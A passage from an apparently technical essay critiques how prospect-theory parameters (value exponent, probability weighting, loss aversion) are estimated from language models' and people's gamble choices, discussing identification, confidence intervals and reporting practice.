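| 5,000 at 0.80, or 3,500 for sure | 1, 1 (EV) | 1.429 | 0.800 | 1.143 | 5,000 |
| | 0.87, 0.81 | 1.364 | 0.737 | 1.005 | 5,000 |
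| | 1.33, 1.16 | 1.607 | 0.824 | 1.325 | 5,000 |
| 7 at 0.10, or 4 at 0.20 | 1, 1 (EV) | 1.750 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 4 |
| | 0.87, 0.81 | 1.627 | 0.592 | 0.964 | 4 |
| | 1.33, 1.16 | 2.105 | 0.436 | 0.918 | 4 |

All three sets give the same three choices. When the payoffs become losses, every choice reverses under each set, so the sets also give the same choices on the other three questions.

The two departures from EV offset each other. In the last pair, a weighting parameter of 0.81 makes the 10% chance of 7 more attractive, but an exponent of 0.87 makes the 7 less valuable relative to the 4. Olmo's weighting parameter makes the 10% chance less attractive, and its exponent makes the 7 more valuable relative to the 4. With a weighting parameter of 0.81, any exponent from about 0.86 to 0.93 gives the EV choices in all three pairs. The range is 0.74 to 1.23 with undistorted probabilities and 0.88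 to 1.48 with a weighting parameter of 1.16.

So if a model always takes the option with the higher EV, its choices can show only that its parameters lie somewhere in this band. The fitting program still has to return a single point, and the limit on sensitivity can affect which one. Ge and colleagues capped sensitivity at 1,000. If they scaled payoffs within each pair, EV at that cap predicts choosing the 100 over the 96 at a rate of 0.97. Olmo's parameters widen the small gap between those two options and raise the predicted rate above 0.99. The program can therefore return an exponent of 1.33 rather than 1 even when the answers show no taste for risk.

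### Four formulas for GPT-5.1

Ge and colleagues fitted several formulas to GPT-5.1's answers to the questions with stated probabilities, and the exponent they estimated for the model depends heavily on the formula.

| Formula | Exponent | Weighting | Loss aversion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV with noise | 1 (fixed) | 1 (fixed) | 1 (fixed) | 1,000 |
| Two sensitivities | 0.87 | 0.81 | none | 1,000 for gains, 802 for losses |
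| Standard prospect theory | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed noise | 338 | 1.34 | 4.13 | 1 (fixed) |

The exponent of 338 makes up for sensitivity being fixed at 1. With payoffs scaled to at most 1, the formula can then predict consistent choices only by making the gaps in value as large as possible. Raising 0.7 to the power 338 gives practically zero, so the sure 3,500 becomes worthless beside the 5,000.

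The published confidence intervals don't resolve the disagreement. For the two-sensitivity formula, the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's exponent is 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the published estimate of 0.87. Ge and colleagues calculated the intervals by simulating choices from the fitted formula and refitting it 1,000 times. Either the refits moved to another part of the band, or the interval and the estimate come from different runs. Several sensitivities have intervals of zero width, such as 832 to 832 for DeepSeek-R1. The fitting program probably never changed these values, since six questions could hardly be enough to estimate a sensitivity so exactly.

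More varied gambles narrowed the band. When payoff histories replaced stated probabilities, both of GPT-5.1's parameters came within 0.01 of 1. Olmo's fell to 0.73 and 0.71, which would mean it had changed from risk-seeking to risk-averse, but the interval for its new exponent, 0.47 to 1.11, still includes 1.

### Loss aversion without mixed gambles

Loss aversion, $\lambda$, is also hard to estimate from these data because no pair mixes gains with losses. In a pure-loss pair, $\lambda$ multiplies the values of both options, so the choice rate depends on $\theta$ and $\lambda$ only through their product, $\theta\lambda$. Adding more pure-loss pairs would not separate them, because the same is true of every such pair.

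Adding pure gains lets the researcher estimate $\theta$ from the gains and then divide it out of the product. This works only if the agent is equally consistent with gains and losses. If it isn't, the difference in consistency shows up as loss aversion. Ge and colleagues replaced $\lambda$ with a second sensitivity for this reason, though they still suggest using the ratio of the two sensitivities as a proxy for loss aversion. That ratio compares how strictly the choices follow value in each domain, but measuring how an agent would trade a loss against a gain requires mixed gambles.

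Fitted loss aversion can be misleading. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it is 3.89 under the standard formula, which would suggest an unusually strong dislike of losses. Under the two-sensitivity formula, the ratio is 244 to 221, or 1.10, and the error is lower (0.053 compared with 0.063). The standard formula could have produced the same fit with a loss aversion of 1.10, so the higher figure probably comes from an incomplete search for the best fit.

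### People with an exponent of 0.04 or 0.87

The human data of Ge and colleagues produce an even larger discrepancy.

| Formula | Exponent | Weighting | Loss aversion | Sensitivity | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.04 | 0.13 | 66 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| Two sensitivities | 0.87 | 0.79 | none | 96 for gains, 0.01 for losses | 0.79 | 0.004 |

The first row describes people who hardly distinguish large prizes from small ones and hate losses. The second describes people whose value function is mildly curved and who choose almost at random between losses. Ge and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to confusing loss aversion with sensitivity, which they think distorts the other parameters in the standard formula.

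That can't be the whole explanation, because the standard formula could have used the second row's exponent and weighting too. With a sensitivity of 96 and loss aversion at its lower limit of 0.01, it predicts the same rates for gains, and rates within 0.002 of one half for losses. People's average answers to six questions simply don't determine four parameters. The published interval for the exponent of 0.87 runs from 0.32 to 3.59. (The simulations behind it appear to assume 20 answers per question, so 360 people may justify a narrower one.)

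The first row is also hard to accept as a description of anyone's choices. With a weighting parameter of 0.13, the curve no longer rises steadily with probability. A 10% chance gets a weight of 0.011, a 33% chance gets 0.009 and an 80% chance gets 0.011. The published formula also predicts that almost everyone would gamble to avoid the sure loss of 3,500, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.004. The program may calculate the value of losses differently from the published formula.

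Ge and colleagues prefer the second row and conclude that people and most of the language models have similar risk preferences and probability weighting. But similar parameters don't imply similar choices when the options are as close in value as those in the second pair. People's parameters (0.87 and 0.79) are almost identical to GPT-5.1's (0.87 and 0.81), yet the small difference reverses the predicted choice in that pair, where the product falls from 1.005 to 0.992 and the sure 3,500 becomes the better option. GPT-5.1 nearly always chose as an EV maximizer would, while people's choices had little to do with EV.

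### Mechanism, summary, or neither

Researchers disagree about what the parameters describe. The most ambitious view is that they describe a mechanism, so a language model with an exponent of 0.87 actually transforms payoffs along a curve with that exponent before comparing options. Jia and colleagues leaned towards this view when they treated each run as a subject with its own preferences.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* presents evidence that a model's reports do not all come from a single value curve. Marks and Vollberg asked language models to rate how a win or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When each amount was in its own prompt, the exponents fitted to the ratings ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 across nine models, so the models often gave extreme ratings even to small amounts. When two of these models rated all the amounts in one prompt, the exponents rose to between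 0.87 and 0.98. In separate prompts, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Yet when choosing, they weighed gains and losses about equally.

One could defend the mechanism by arguing that ratings of feelings and choices between gambles draw on different processes. That is possible, but the curve would then apply only to the choice task, and evidence for it would have to come from something other than the choices used to fit it.

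Ge and colleagues more modestly call their estimates a compact summary of behavior, which avoids any claim about what happens inside the model. They advise readers to rely on broad comparisons between models rather than on precise values. But the conclusions drawn from a summary should not change when the researcher rewrites the formula, and some of theirs do. People resemble the language models under one formula but differ sharply from them under the other.

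Under the stricter condition in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, researchers should first show that prospect theory fits a model's choices and that its parameters are stable when the wording changes. In the paper's results, prospect theory predicted Qwen2.5-14B's choices badly, yet the model's estimated loss aversion had a narrow 95% interval of 1.80 to 2.01. The interval is narrow because the researchers simulated new choices from the fitted theory. It measures sampling error on the assumption that the theory is true, so it can't show whether the theory is wrong, and fit has to be checked separately.

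Besides checking fit and stability, a researcher has to show that clearly different parameters would predict worse, which statisticians call identification. GPT-5.1 passes any test of fit on the three pairs, but its exponent is still uninformative. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) examines identification for a model of choice in which the agent forms its own probabilities. It finds that choices under uncertainty identify the sensitivity, but give only weak information about the probabilities and utilities behind them.

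### The same dispute about people

Ge and colleagues justify their caution partly by citing *Is Prospect Theory Really a Theory of Choice?*, a 2024 working paper by Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieider and Wu. Its experiment, like the one in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking* (Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider, 2023), presented identical choices either in lists or one at a time. The lists produced the fourfold pattern. When people saw the choices one at a time, they avoided risk with unlikely gains and sought it with unlikely losses, the reverse of what the pattern predicts. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *Prospect Theory in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, likewise found the fourfold pattern when people priced gambles but not when they chose between a gamble and its expected value.

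An agent can turn down a long shot even if its weighting parameter is below 1. An agent with a value exponent of 0.60 and a weighting parameter of 0.80 overweights a 10% chance, giving it a weight of 0.144. It still prefers a sure 10 dollars to a 10% chance of 100, because it values 10 dollars at 0.251 of the value of 100. With the median human parameters from 1992, the gamble is worth 0.186 of the value of 100 dollars and the sure amount 0.132, so the agent gambles. Whether an agent takes long shots therefore depends on both the curvature of its value function and its probability weighting.

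A large review, *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It combined 812 human estimates from 166 papers. Lists that elicit certainty equivalents gave exponents about 0.25 higher and weighting parameters about 0.17 lower than single choices did. The elicitation method was the best predictor of the parameters that the researchers found. The study characteristics they recorded together explained about half of the variation in curvature and about a fifth of the variation in weighting. They caution that the studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the method caused the differences.

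Imai and colleagues, like Ge and colleagues, treat the parameters as summaries of tendencies in risk-taking. Their results suggest that the parameters reflect both the chooser and the method used to elicit the choices. The human weighting parameter of 0.61 was estimated from choice lists, so it is a poor benchmark for a language model that chose between pairs of gambles. A fairer benchmark would come from people who chose between the same pairs.

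Some economists doubt that the parameters concern risk at all. In an experiment by Oprea, participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for sure. They showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion for both. A reanalysis, *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attributes this result to the 75% of participants who made mistakes on comprehension questions.

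Mirrors would be a useful test for language models if researchers first checked that the model understands them. Suppose a conversational model undervalued the mirror, 80% of $5,000 for sure, as much as it undervalued an 80% chance of $5,000. Its low exponent would then describe trouble with multiplication rather than risk aversion.

### When a summary is useful

A few parameters can still replace a long table of choice rates when the researcher fits the same formula and noise rule to each language model's choices between the same gambles, and those gambles identify the parameters. Marks and Vollberg come close to meeting these conditions for loss aversion, since all nine of their models faced mixed gambles drawn from the same range of amounts. Their estimates support the broad conclusion that most of these models show little loss aversion, but there is no point in ranking a model at 1.04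 above one at 1.03.

Researchers can also use the parameters to track one model over time, for example before and after further training. A shift in the exponent shows that the model's choices have changed in some way, but not why. When the aim is only to predict choices among similar gambles, it hardly matters whether the exponent is 0.87 or 1.33, as long as the predictions are right. Problems arise when a report applies the numbers to other gambles or treats them as a description of the model's character.

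### What to report beside the parameters

A report should first compare the held-out errors of expected value, expected utility and prospect theory under the same noise rule, so that readers can see how much the extra parameters improve the predictions. It should also give the range of parameters that fit about equally well, and mark any estimate that stopped at a limit of the search. In one condition of *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, the interval for Qwen2.5-7B's loss aversion ran from 0.01 to 4.00, the whole range the search allowed.

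Readers can use raw choice rates for each gamble and each order of the options to check how well the fitted parameters describe the choices. Marks and Vollberg published rates grouped by whether the gamble had a higher or lower expected value than the sure option.

| Language model | Loss aversion | Took the gamble when its EV was higher | Took the gamble when its EV was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
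| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 1.19 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 1.03 | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| llama-4-maverick | 1.59 | 31.9% | 22.8% |

The rates show that llama-4-maverick barely distinguishes good gambles from bad ones, though from the second column alone it looks like a more loss-averse version of claude-sonnet-4.5. Similarly, gpt-4o-mini took 53.6% of the gambles with the lower expected value, which would be hard to predict from its loss aversion of 0.88.

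A report should include predictions for new gambles, made before the model answers. Two questions would be enough to distinguish the three parameter sets that predict the same choices for all of Ge and colleagues' pairs. Each question offers a choice between a 50% chance of 100 and a sure amount.

| Exponent, weighting | Certainty equivalent | Gamble or sure 45 | Gamble or sure 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
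| 1, 1 (EV) | 50.0 | gamble | sure 55 |
| 0.87, 0.81 | 43.5 | sure 45 | sure 55 |
| 1.33, 1.16 | 58.7 | gamble | gamble |

The 20-token gamble that Mikaelson and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 comes close to such a test. On their list of sure amounts, an agent with the parameters 0.87 and 0.81 would show a certainty equivalent of about 8.5, and one with 1.33 and 1.16 would show about 11.5. GPT-5.1's average was 9.29, closer to the 9.5 of an EV maximizer that takes the sure amount in a tie than to either of these values. The comparison is inexact because the prompts differed from those of Ge and colleagues and the average includes formats without written reasoning.
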